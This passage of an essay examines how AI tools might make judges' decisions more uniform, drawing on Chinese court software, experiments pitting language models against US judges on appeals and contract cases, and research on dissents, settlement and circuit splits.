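In Pakistan, any convergence would be a side effect of a tool meant to save time, whereas Chinese courts have built pressure towards uniformity into their software. Luo uses fieldwork and documents to describe how this works in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*.

Before ruling, a judge must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. The software then compares the judge's draft with earlier rulings and administrative guidelines, and issues a warning if the draft diverges. Some platforms also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the draft must justify it to the court's leadership before proceeding. Some courts are experimenting with software that writes the whole judgment from templates. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province described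 the result as "multiple-choice justice".

The deviation alert arrives after the judge has drafted a decision. The doctors in the prostate study rarely changed a score they had already recorded, but they could ignore the software without consequences. A Chinese judge has to defend the draft to a superior, so when the judge thinks the unusual outcome is only slightly better, it will often be easier to accept the usual one.

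Under this arrangement, court leaders receive a judge's reasons for departing from earlier rulings, but lawyers and the public see only the final judgment. If a judge disagrees with the earlier rulings but follows them anyway, readers of the judgment can't tell. The published judgment may then be among the similar cases the next judge finds, so a practice that began in a few courts could come to look like a consensus.

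Luo connects the system to the Communist Party's view of judicial discretion as a political risk, and reports that some judges now start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it. He does not measure how much the alerts have changed decisions. A defender of the system could point to the same unequal treatment that troubled Kahneman and American reformers. Unlike this system, however, the American sentencing guidelines were public rules that lawyers could read and criticise.

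### Models and judges decide the same appeal

Chinese court authorities decide what their software treats as normal. When judges elsewhere use a commercial language model, nobody in the court system has chosen which way it pulls them. Researchers can find out by giving the model cases that judges have already decided.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. An international tribunal had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The commander argued that the prosecution had to prove he had directed his support specifically at the crimes.

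Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received an earlier appeal decision that required proof of this "specific direction", which favoured reversing the conviction. The other half received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His later behaviour had no legal bearing on his guilt.

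Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows how often each group, including 91 law students who had also decided the appeal, upheld the conviction. These rates are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent points towards | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
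| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The largest gap is in the first row, where precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic man. GPT-4o upheld it every time, but most of the judges did not. If 40% of judges would uphold a conviction, two judges picked at random would reach opposite results almost half the time. If all of them had followed GPT-4o, they would never have disagreed. The judges' percentages are based on only about eight people in each row, which may explain the odd result that judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when precedent was on his side.

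Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions but, on the whole, not the judges'. Even when the earlier decision pointed towards reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 76% of runs, compared with about 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming, since appeals courts usually affirm. A judge who relied on GPT-4o might therefore follow precedent more closely and also defer more to the lower court.

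The researchers tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good conduct and dismissed it. When they told it to use legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules, it still upheld the sympathetic man's conviction and gave policy reasons. Sympathy did have a measurable effect when they asked the model to assess the ruling as a legal scholar rather than as a judge.

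The judges' written reasons suggest an explanation. None of the 31 mentioned sympathy, even though it clearly seems to have affected them. A model trained on judicial opinions learns the reasons that judges give in public, which are mostly about statutes and precedents, and has little chance to learn any real reasons that judges leave out.

The influence of sympathy may not be worth preserving. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the judges may also have been reacting to nationality. Posner and Saran defend the judges more generally, arguing that judges who can depart from a rule can avoid absurd or unjust results, and that a court system benefits from having judges with different philosophies. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did. Anyone who thinks the model was the better judge must apparently accept that students are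 better judges than professionals. But students could be better at applying precedent in a one-hour exercise and still be worse at the rest of the job.

### A routine case with a clear rule

An international war-crimes appeal is an unusual task for an American judge. The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an ordinary car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger was badly injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time limited such damages to $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

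The answer depended on which state the judge was sitting in. Wyoming has a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. In every version of the case, the accident happened in one state and both people lived in the other, so the two tests always gave opposite answers. The experiment also varied which party deserved more sympathy.

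GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and the judges chose it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The judges leaned toward avoiding the $250,000 limit, which the law required in 46% of their cases but only 31% of them applied. This tendency was stronger under South Dakota's looser standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (eight). Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation.

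If GPT-5 had advised these judges and they had followed it, passengers in identical cases would all have received the same award. That would have been fairer, but the judges' disagreement was evidence that South Dakota's standard may not have a single right answer, and a model that gives the same answer every time provides no such evidence. Posner and Saran doubt that judges who applied the law of the accident state were necessarily wrong, since the standard tells them to weigh several connections. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the hospital treatment and the accident were all there.

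Second, the judges' reluctance matched doubts elsewhere in the legal system about limits on damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such limits. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down its state's limit in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. It relied on the right to a jury trial, so its ruling does not prove that the judges in the experiment were correct. But someone looking for unpopular rules would have learned more from the judges' decisions than from GPT-5's.

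Newer models tend to be stricter, though the trend is uneven. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose the expected law every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. In the war-crimes appeal, the average gap between Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions and the judges' rate was about 0.6, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4o. However, Gemini read the full documents, while GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the longest ones.

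A consistent model can still be wrong. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, always chose the state where both people lived, which was the expected answer in every South Dakota case and the wrong one in every Wyoming case. Judges who followed GPT-4.1 would have agreed with one another as completely as judges who followed GPT-5, but those in Wyoming would all have broken a clear rule.

These experiments compare models working alone with judges working alone. The judges did not see a model's answer before ruling, so the results indicate which way AI assistance might pull them but not how far. The judges also had limited time and no law clerks, and some of their departures from the law may have been mistakes, such as misreading where the passenger lived.

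### Ordinary and unusual contract terms

In contract cases, AI assistance pulls judges towards what people normally agree. Contracts often fail to cover the event that causes a dispute, and a court may then have to supply the missing term. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well readers can do this. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had written, described a dispute that depended on it and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. In one case, a rapper cancelled a concert after a fall, and the question was whether his booking agency could still collect its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless the agency's gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

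Across three such contracts, 465 members of the public answered correctly 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges 59% of the time. Six language models averaged 88%. The hidden clause provided the correct answer to check these responses against. This partly answers critics such as James Grimmelmann and his co-authors, who argue that no experiment can show whether an AI has interpreted a legal text correctly, because there is no accessible truth for comparison.

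But many correct answers came from general expectations about what such contracts contain. The models still scored 68% when given only each contract's title and the dispute. To see whether the results held beyond those three contracts, Arbel and Hoffman tested the models on 119 others, most of them from 2026. The models recovered 87% of the hidden terms, including 93.6% of those that matched the usual market or legal default and 59.8% of those that departed from it. No human readers saw these contracts, so the 59.8% can't be compared with the lawyers' 59%. A model also decided which terms were unusual, and judging by the percentages, only about 22 were.

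The models were clearly using the text they were given, because a model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero on the unusual ones. Even so, they failed on unusual terms about six times as often as on standard ones (40.2% against 6.4%). Some parties give up money or other advantages to obtain an unusual term, and they would be the most likely to lose what they had bargained for if judges used these models to fill gaps.

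Consulting a different model would often not help, because the six models tended to fail on the same contracts, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their errors. All six missed the same five contracts, each with a term that reversed a usual default, and in two of the five every model chose the same wrong answer. Something similar happened in one of the original three disputes, about surplus bottles made for a tea company. Of 84 runs that had correctly found the company liable, none identified the right price, and 81 chose the same wrong one. People did much better on that question. If several judges had each consulted a different model about the price, they would probably have agreed on the wrong one, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

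The test fits gaps where the parties had agreed on a term without writing it down, or would have agreed if they had thought about it. Arbel and Hoffman guess that most live disputes are of this kind. They accept that the test reveals little when the parties disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap. Those cases have no agreed term to recover, and a model's answer about what is normal would be closer to a policy choice.

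### The worry about a narrowing common law

Much of the law in countries such as England, Canada and the United States is common law, which judges develop by deciding cases and explaining their reasons. Lawyers worry that AI will narrow the range of reasons judges consider. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, sets out this worry in detail. A judge who asks an AI to summarize the facts or the law gradually becomes the editor of a text rather than its author. If many judges edit text from the same few models, their arguments may become more alike, and later judges will have fewer arguments to draw on.

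The columnist accepts that some conformity is good, since judges must follow precedent and write in a form that lawyers can use, but thinks judges should choose the conventions they converge on. Model defaults come from training data and developers' decisions, made without the courts in mind. The column cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and tended to recommend prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the prompt asked for the defence's perspective. The columnist also quotes a senior English judge who fears a "gradual drift" from standard prompts and summaries to standard outcomes.

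There is no evidence yet of this drift in actual judgments. The column is based mainly on studies of essays, and the columnist agrees that the risk depends on how deeply judges rely on AI. For the American judges who use AI only for research, any narrowing would have to come through the sources they read, which is harder to detect than borrowed phrasing.

Experience with older tools suggests that judges may not be easily influenced. Many American courts give judges a statistical score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on these scores and concluded that they have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. Judges often override them. If judges are just as independent when they use language models, their decisions will become only slightly more alike.

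There is reason for caution about that reply, because most of the scores in the review are simple formulas that use a few recorded facts. A judge who disagrees with such a score can ignore it. A language model can also find the precedents, summarise the evidence and draft the reasons, so a judge may accept much of its work without ever seeing a recommendation they could reject.

Judges' sentences can also become much more alike while the average barely changes. If an assistant suggests six years to the two judges who would give three and nine years for the same offence, and each moves two thirds of the way towards the suggestion, they end at five and seven years. The gap between them shrinks from six years to two, but the average is still six years, so a study that measured only the average would find no effect.

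## What dissents and judges' individual records tell lawyers and higher courts

Lawyers would be among the first to notice if judges began to decide alike, because they estimate what a case is worth partly by who will hear it. Most civil claims settle before trial, and the amount depends on what each side expects the judge to do. Both sides use the judge's past rulings to help predict this. In appeals courts, where several judges decide together, a judge who disagrees with the result can publish a dissent. Lawyers and higher courts read dissents for signs that a ruling is wrong or may not last.

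### How a judge's record affects a settlement

Suppose a supplier sues a customer for $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $50,000. If the supplier's chance of winning is *p*, a trial is worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $50,000 to the supplier and costs the customer *p* × $1,000,000 + $50,000. Both sides gain from any settlement between those amounts.

If the judge has sided with suppliers in six of ten similar cases, and that record is a fair guide, *p* is 60% and the case should settle for between $550,000 and $650,000. If another judge in the same court has sided with suppliers in only two of ten, the same claim before that judge should settle for between $150,000 and $250,000.

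The judge's record also makes it easier to settle. Without it, the supplier might put its chances at 70% while the customer put them at 50%. The supplier would refuse anything under $650,000, and the customer would pay no more than $550,000. Together they would spend $100,000 on a trial because they disagreed about the judge. With these costs and this claim, the parties can settle only if the supplier's estimate is no more than ten percentage points above the customer's.

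Ten cases are a small sample, though. A judge who sides with suppliers 60% of the time in the long run will often do so in four or five cases out of ten, or in seven or eight. An estimate from such a record can easily be wrong by 15 percentage points, or $150,000, which is more than the parties' whole bargaining range.

Lex Machina, which belongs to the legal publisher LexisNexis, and the analytics service in the Westlaw database sell figures on individual American judges, such as how often they grant a particular type of motion and how long their cases take. Context, another LexisNexis product, identifies the precedents and passages a judge cites most often, so a lawyer can learn which arguments the judge likes as well as the odds of winning. Lawyers who appear before a judge every month probably know much of this already, so the products should help outsiders most. Like the asylum judges'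 grant rates, the figures can mislead unless the court assigns cases at random.

A judge who starts using an AI assistant may also begin to rule differently than their record suggests. Until enough new rulings accumulated, lawyers would be estimating what cases are worth from habits the judge no longer had. This is a prediction, and it would apply mainly to judges who let the assistant influence the result.

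A French law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban because profiles of individual judges could expose them to pressure and encourage litigants to shop for a favourable court. Lawyers may still analyse decisions statistically, but not judge by judge. French judges also deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, so litigants can't learn about individual judges that way either.

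French courts still function, which is evidence that litigation does not depend on knowing each judge's habits. But the ban hides differences between judges without removing them. Two people with identical claims may still get different results, and neither can easily find out that the judge was the reason. If AI assistance made judges decide alike, they would at least treat those two people equally.

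### Would uniform judges be easier to predict?

Lawyers might not miss judges' individual records if every judge gave the same answer. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI serves as the courts. The model decides disputes and can give people advisory opinions before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a statute as written, have to welcome such a system.

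Suppose the supplier's claim against the customer turns on a disputed legal argument that four of the court's ten judges accept. Before the court assigns a judge, the supplier has a 40% chance of winning, and the claim should settle for between $350,000 and $450,000. If an AI assistant then leads all ten judges to the majority's answer, the supplier is sure to lose, and the claim is worth at most the $50,000 the customer would save by avoiding a trial. Suppliers would stop bringing such claims, and everybody could plan around a known rule. That seems a clear improvement for most routine disputes, and it is no argument against it that lawyers would no longer have a reason to study judges' habits.

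Judges who differ can still be predictable if each is consistent. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material to learn the preferences and legal commitments of the sitting justices. For the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 74% of individual votes and 82% of case outcomes, better than earlier forecasting methods. The Supreme Court is a favourable setting for such a test because the same nine justices normally hear every case. In a trial court, nobody can use a judge's record until the case is assigned to a judge. Records therefore help parties already in a lawsuit more than people trying to avoid one.

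Uniformity also changes what claims are worth. When four judges in ten accepted the argument, suppliers who relied on it won 40% of the time. Once all the judges follow the majority, those suppliers always lose, while a claim that six judges in ten would have accepted always succeeds. The court has then settled a disputed question without anyone arguing it out, and the assistant's influence on the outcome may have had little to do with which view was better. Someone who thinks the majority is usually right will still be content with these results.

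The suppliers' lawyers also lose evidence about whether their argument could win on appeal. In the divided court, they could read the opinions of the four judges who accepted it, see which facts had persuaded them, and estimate whether an appeals court might agree. In the uniform court, no judge has recently accepted the argument. A lawyer can confidently tell the client that it will fail this year, but has much less evidence about whether it is a bad argument or a good one that the assistant does not favour. The client needs to know which it is when deciding whether to pay for an appeal. The loss is small where the law is settled and the sums are modest, and larger where lawyers are still testing new kinds of claim.

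### Why judges often keep their disagreement to themselves

Judges on appeals courts can leave more direct evidence of disagreement. US federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three, and two votes are enough. A dissent by the third judge does not change the result or bind later courts.

Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, who was then a federal appeals judge, tried to explain when judges bother to write one. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), they treat the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. The benefits are the chance of influencing the law and whatever reputation the dissent earns. One cost is the effort of writing it. The other is a cost to collegiality, because the majority has to answer the dissent's arguments and may resent having to do so, and the dissenter will sit with the same colleagues for years. A judge dissents only if:

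benefit of dissenting > cost of effort + cost to collegiality

If the drawbacks of dissenting are serious enough, a judge will join an opinion that he or she thinks is wrong. Epstein, Landes and Posner call this dissent aversion.

Epstein, Landes and Posner's data from the federal appeals courts fit their model. Judges dissented less often in courts with heavier caseloads, where writing a dissent takes time from more pressing work, and more often in courts with greater ideological differences among the judges. They also dissented more often in courts with more members, as one would expect if collegiality discourages dissent, since any two judges on a large court sit together less often. Majority opinions were longer when a colleague had dissented, which suggests that dissents make extra work for the majority. The relationships with caseload, ideology and opinion length also held at the Supreme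 Court. They also found that courts rarely cite dissents, so most dissenters get little in return for their effort.

These are correlations, and courts with heavy caseloads differ from others in more than how much time their judges have. Still, the findings make it unsafe to treat a unanimous opinion as proof that the judges agreed. One of the three may have disagreed, but not strongly enough to take on the burdens of dissenting.

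The possibility of a dissent can influence a decision even when nobody writes one. *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, by Beim and Kastellec, studied death penalty cases in the federal appeals courts and found that ideologically mixed panels decided differently from uniform ones, and that the potential for dissent played a significant part. Two judges who know that the third may dissent publicly have a reason to moderate their ruling, and if they moderate it enough, the third judge signs it. The number of published dissents therefore understates how much disagreement affects the law. If an AI assistant led the third judge to see the case as the other two did, it could remove that restraint without reducing the number of dissents.

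### How a dissent helps a higher court choose what to review

Dissenting brings a judge some trouble, which also makes a dissent more believable. Higher courts can review only a small share of the decisions below them, and they know much less about each case than the judges who decided it. A dissenter knows the case well and chose to object despite the trouble.

Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, compare the dissenter to a whistleblower. In their mathematical model, a judge can signal to a higher court that the lower court has not complied with the higher court's law, but must give something up to do so. The signal is most informative when it is rare. The presence of a potential whistleblower can make lower courts more compliant, but beyond a certain point further whistleblowing makes them less compliant. This might happen because, if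 a colleague will object whatever they do, the two judges in the majority gain less by following the higher court's law, and the higher court has less reason to investigate the objection.

A federal appeals court can rehear a panel's decision with all or most of its judges sitting, known as en banc review, but it rarely does. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2015), in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, report that a dissent made such review more likely when the dissenter was arguing against his or her own usual preferences. If a conservative judge objects that a conservative ruling has gone too far, the objection probably comes from something in the law or the facts, because that judge had reasons to like the result. If the same judge objects to a liberal ruling, the full court learns less, because a conservative might have objected even if the panel had followed precedent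 carefully.

Dissents also had the most influence when the panel was already most likely to have departed from the law. Beim and colleagues conclude that dissents help appeals courts focus their limited attention on the cases that most need it.

The full court treats dissents that go against the dissenter's usual preferences differently from those that fit them, even though both kinds appear in contested cases. This weakens the alternative explanation that dissents tend to appear in difficult and important cases, which would attract review anyway. If that explanation is right, a higher court would lose less without dissents than these results suggest.

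Some judges have openly used dissents to attract the Supreme Court's attention. When an appeals court refuses to rehear a case en banc, a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent from the refusal. According to the legal news site Above the Law, Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had a strong record of getting the Supreme Court to review and usually reverse his court's rulings this way. O'Scannlain was a conservative on a court with many liberal judges, and the Supreme Court was also fairly conservative at the time, so the justices might have disliked the same rulings without his help, but they would first have had to find them among thousands.

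Separate opinions (dissents, and concurrences by judges who agree with the result) have become more common in the federal appeals courts. Larsen and Devins (2026), in *Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, think this is probably due in part to increasing polarisation in judicial appointments. If they are right, many of the additional dissents come from judges objecting to the other side's results, which is the less informative kind. Because separate opinions were already becoming more common, a rise in dissents after judges start using AI would not be enough to show that AI caused it.

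### How dissents shape later cases

Lawyers read dissents for ideas about what to argue next. Baird and Jacobi (2009), in *How the Dissent Becomes the Majority*, propose that some Supreme Court justices dissent partly to show future litigants how to win. A justice who has lost on one issue can point out that the case also raises another, on which the majority would split. If lawyers bring similar cases and argue them on the second issue, the dissenters may gain enough votes to form a majority.

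The main example is a park in Macon, Georgia. Augustus Bacon, a US senator, had left the city land for a whites-only park. In time the city admitted Black residents, and the park's board sued. The city then gave up control so that private trustees could restore segregation. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that the park had to be treated as a public institution, bound by the Fourteenth Amendment. Three justices dissented, including Hugo Black, who wrote that nothing in the Constitution compelled a city to hold property it did not want, and that Georgia's courts should decide the effect of a Georgia will.

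Bacon's heirs then sued to get the land back. The Georgia Supreme Court agreed that segregation was an essential part of the will, so the land had to return to the family. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Black wrote the majority opinion upholding that ruling, and the city lost the park. The three earlier dissenters had gained the votes of a new Chief Justice, Warren Burger, and of Justice Byron White. Baird and Jacobi think the argument about state power had persuaded White. A dissent can help bring back a result that most people would now deplore, as well as help correct an error.

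To find out whether this happens regularly, Baird and Jacobi examined Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1985 in eleven areas of law, such as criminal rights and taxation. They found roughly 170 dissents that raised the balance of power between the states and the federal government when the majority had not mentioned it. For every five of these dissents, on average, one additional majority opinion relying on federal and state power followed in the same area six years later.

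That result is weaker than it sounds. Baird and Jacobi estimated the effect separately for each of the six years after a dissent, and only the sixth year stood out. Its significance level (0.08) falls short of the usual standard unless one assumes in advance that the effect must be positive. If dissents had no effect and the yearly estimates were independent, at least one of the six would reach that level about 39% of the time. But Baird and Jacobi had reasons to expect a delay of four to six years. Baird's earlier research had found that politically prominent decisions influence the Court's caseload after four or five years, and a dispute about state power usually has to wait until a government does something that somebody can challenge.

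The results on the direction of the law are more persuasive. Baird and Jacobi scored each decision by the average ideology of the justices in the majority, with higher scores for more conservative decisions. Six years after a conservative dissent about federal and state power, decisions on that subject in the same area had moved 0.14 points toward the conservative side. After a liberal dissent, they had moved 0.22 points toward the liberal side. These shifts are about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations of the changes in the Court's position over the period. In cases the Court had decided by 5–4 or 6–3, the shift after conservative dissents was 0.29, twice as large, as one would expect if dissents work by drawing one or two votes away from the majority. Chance seems unlikely to produce movements in opposite directions, each matching the side that had dissented.

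Baird and Jacobi accounted for changes in the Court's ideological centre, but they did not observe lawyers changing their arguments after reading dissents. The justices, including the dissenters, choose which cases to hear, so some of the effect may come from justices picking suitable cases that lawyers would have brought anyway.

In *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, Hinkle and Nelson (2017) studied whether later majorities cite dissents, using 5,795 Supreme Court dissents written between 1937 and 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, later majority opinions cited 923 of them, about 16%, at least once in a way that was not negative. This is consistent with Epstein, Landes and Posner's view that courts seldom cite dissents, since the 16% includes dissents cited only once in several decades.

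Hinkle and Nelson expected later majorities to cite memorable dissents more often. They counted emotional words and distinctive words, both of which people tend to remember, and defined distinctive words as the rarest tenth of words in use. Dissents with more negative emotional words and more distinctive words received more citations from later majorities, while positive emotional words made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether the dissenter ended with "I dissent" or the more polite "I respectfully dissent".

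One of the best-known successful dissents is Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's in a 1983 abortion case from Akron, Ohio. She proposed that courts ask whether a restriction placed an undue burden on women, a looser test than the one in *Roe v. Wade*. The Court adopted an undue burden test in 1992 and kept it until it overturned the constitutional right to abortion thirty years later. O'Connor's dissent contained 55 negative emotional words, compared with an average of 27, and 126 distinctive words, compared with an average of 31. But a long dissent contains more words of every kind, and O'Connor co-wrote the controlling opinion in 1992 with two other justices, so her dissent's vivid language may not explain why the Court adopted the test.

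Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward, in *When Dissents Matter*, found from the justices' private papers and other records that majorities respond to dissents that threaten their opinions, and that careful dissenting arguments can persuade them. A dissent may therefore have had much of its influence before anyone outside the court reads it.

### What happens if dissents become cheap

AI can reduce the effort of writing a dissent. *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re 2024) predicts that courts will write much more when good judicial writing is easier to produce, and that they might explain even routine rulings they now issue without explanation. The paper doesn't forecast the number of dissents, but a rise would be consistent with its argument and with Epstein, Landes and Posner's finding that judges dissent less when they are busy. AI would also reduce some of the strain that dissents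 put on collegiality, since the majority could answer them with less work, though colleagues might still resent them.

Judges could also spend the time they save on something else. In Pakistan, districts where more judges had received JudgeGPT resolved more cases, which suggests that judges spent some of that time clearing the backlog. No data yet show whether AI has changed how often appeals judges dissent. In the survey of federal judges, hardly any respondents used AI for drafting, and very few sat on appeals courts.

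An invented example shows what a higher court could gain or lose. Suppose appeals panels make 1,000 rulings, of which 100 contain a serious error, and the full court has time to review 30. It picks at random from the rulings with a dissent, then from the rest if those run out. The table compares three situations.

| Situation | Flawed rulings with a dissent | Sound rulings with a dissent | Share of dissents that mark an error | Errors found in 30 reviews |
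|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissents take effort | 20 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 53% | About 16 |
| AI makes dissents cheap | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 25% | 7 or 8 |
| Judges start from a shared AI draft | 8 of 100 | 4 of 900 | 67% | About 10 |

When dissents take little effort to write, three times as many errors have a dissent attached, but the full court finds only half as many errors as before because it spends most of its reviews on sound rulings. The extra dissents would help a court that had time to review all 240 of them, or one that could read them quickly and set aside the weak ones. Setting aside the weak ones may not be easy, though. Re worries that AI will produce sophisticated arguments for the losing side even in cases that common sense and a simple legal argument now settle, so that easy cases start to look hard.

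Some dissents would lose less of their value than others. AI makes dissents easier to write, but it does not make judges more comfortable opposing a result that they and their usual allies would like. If that discomfort is what makes such dissents believable, they should remain informative even when drafting takes no effort, and a higher court short of time could reasonably look for them first. This is an inference from the findings of Beim and colleagues, whose data come from a period when judges and their clerks wrote dissents without AI.

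Vivid writing might lose value faster. A word is distinctive only if other people seldom use it. If every judge asked an AI for striking phrases, those phrases would stand out less. Something like this may have begun before AI. SCOTUSblog reported that, of the 37 justices who had joined the Court since 1937, the ten who used the most negative emotional words per dissent had all arrived after 1981. Hinkle suggested that the justices might be in a kind of arms race for attention. Re expects AI to start a similar contest between judges who use it to sound persuasive and a public that becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled.

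In the table's last row, the judges see fewer problems. If all three members of a panel begin with the same summary or draft, an issue it leaves out may not occur to any of them, so none would dissent over it. Two thirds of the few remaining dissents mark a real error, so a court that judged its dissenters by how often they were right would think they had improved, even though 92 of the 100 flawed rulings would have no dissent. Radiologists in the fracture study also agreed more when they had AI, but left a few more real fractures unmarked. It is unknown whether shared drafts would affect appeals judges the same way, because judges also hear arguments from opposing lawyers, who have every reason to mention what a summary omits.

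The effect would depend on how judges use the AI. Re points out that judges sometimes discover while writing that their planned opinion does not hold together, and he expects this to happen less often when an AI can write a plausible opinion for almost any position. Judges may also stop hearing objections from law clerks. Clerk turnover would then affect the writing less, so each judge's opinions should become more consistent and that judge's record easier for lawyers to use. But if judges ask the AI for the strongest arguments on both sides before they decide, Re thinks cases might seem harder than they first appeared. Those judges could end up disagreeing more, and for better reasons.

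Re also considers whether a court could require a neutrally tested AI to write a dissent from every opinion, including those of trial judges, who have no colleagues to dissent. If the judges received it before they ruled, it might expose weaknesses in a decision that everyone had found easy. A human dissenter may also avoid the best argument because it contradicts something he or she once wrote, a constraint the AI would not have.

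Such a dissent could give lawyers an argument, but not evidence that a judge who knew the case believed it. According to Baird and Jacobi, litigants need to know which issue might divide the majority, and they learn this partly from which justices have committed themselves to it. If every ruling came with an AI dissent, the dissents would not help a higher court choose which rulings to review first unless it could judge the strength of each argument itself. Re thinks readers faced with so much persuasive writing may stop reading the reasons and look instead at who voted for the result.

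## How disagreement between courts informs and changes the law

Dissents record disagreement within a court, but courts also disagree with one another, and in the United States this can leave federal law different from one region to the next. Twelve regional courts of appeals each hear appeals from their own part of the country, and a thirteenth handles patents and some other specialised subjects. When a court of appeals publishes a ruling on a legal question, the trial judges in its region and its own later panels must follow it, but the other courts of appeals need not. If two of them answer the same question differently, the conflict is called a circuit split. *Twelve Sisters* (Shauku, 2018) repeats an example from earlier research, in which kidnapping someone during a bank robbery was one federal offence in the Ninth Circuit and two in the Tenth.

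Splits are common. In *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, counted 97 that arose or deepened during 2025 and remained unresolved the following July, including 28 in criminal law. The real number is probably higher, because the list covers only subjects of interest to Congress and rulings in which the court itself acknowledged the conflict. The Supreme Court can settle a split for the whole country, but it decided only 68 argued cases in the term that began in October 2024. Often about 70% of the cases it takes involve an apparent conflict between lower courts.

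The U.S. Supreme Court sometimes leaves a question alone so that more courts can answer it first, a practice lawyers call percolation. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that it "may yield a better informed and more enduring final pronouncement". If AI assistance led the courts of appeals to the same answers, the justices would have fewer competing answers to learn from.

### When the Supreme Court should step in

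Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, treat the justices' choice of when to settle a new legal question as an optimal-stopping problem, a decision about when to stop gathering information and act. The question has two possible answers, and the justices are unsure which they would prefer if they knew how each would work. Courts of appeals rule one after another, and each sometimes picks the wrong answer. After every ruling, the justices update their view of which answer is better and either settle the question or wait for another court.

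Waiting to settle a legal question does a little harm while the question is open and more once courts are in conflict, because people in similar situations then live under different rules. Settling it too early risks imposing the wrong rule on the whole country.

Suppose each court is right 70% of the time and the justices begin with no view. If the first court chooses A, the justices should think A is 70% likely to be right. If the second court chooses B, their confidence in A should return to 50%. Deciding the question now would be a guess, so it may be worth letting the conflict continue until more courts have ruled. But suppose six courts choose A before a seventh chooses B. The justices' confidence in A should fall only from 99.4% to 98.6%. They would learn almost nothing from another ruling, and waiting would prolong the conflict, so they should settle the question at once.

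The value of waiting also depends on how reliable the lower courts are. One ruling would be enough if they never made mistakes, and a hundred would be useless if they were no better than a coin toss, so the justices gain most from waiting when the lower courts are moderately reliable. A court that rules against its political leanings also gives the justices stronger evidence than one that rules in line with them, just as a dissent is stronger evidence when the dissenter might have been expected to like the result.

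Clark and Kastellec tested the prediction about timing on 336 splits that the Supreme Court resolved between 1985 and 1995. An average of 4.5 courts had ruled on each question before the justices settled it. The Court stepped in immediately in 46% of cases when the conflict arose at the second ruling, and in 71% when it arose at the seventh.

The pattern fits the model, but the data contain only conflicts that the Court resolved, so they can't show how often it ignored one. Few conflicts began as late as the seventh ruling, which makes the 71% less certain. A Court that wanted only to correct outliers, not learn from them, would also act quickly when one court broke with six others.

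### How judges who disagree can improve a rule

Disagreement can also change the law without help from a higher court. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models this process. A judge who dislikes a precedent usually cannot discard it, but can distinguish it by pointing to a fact that makes the new case different and deciding that case another way.

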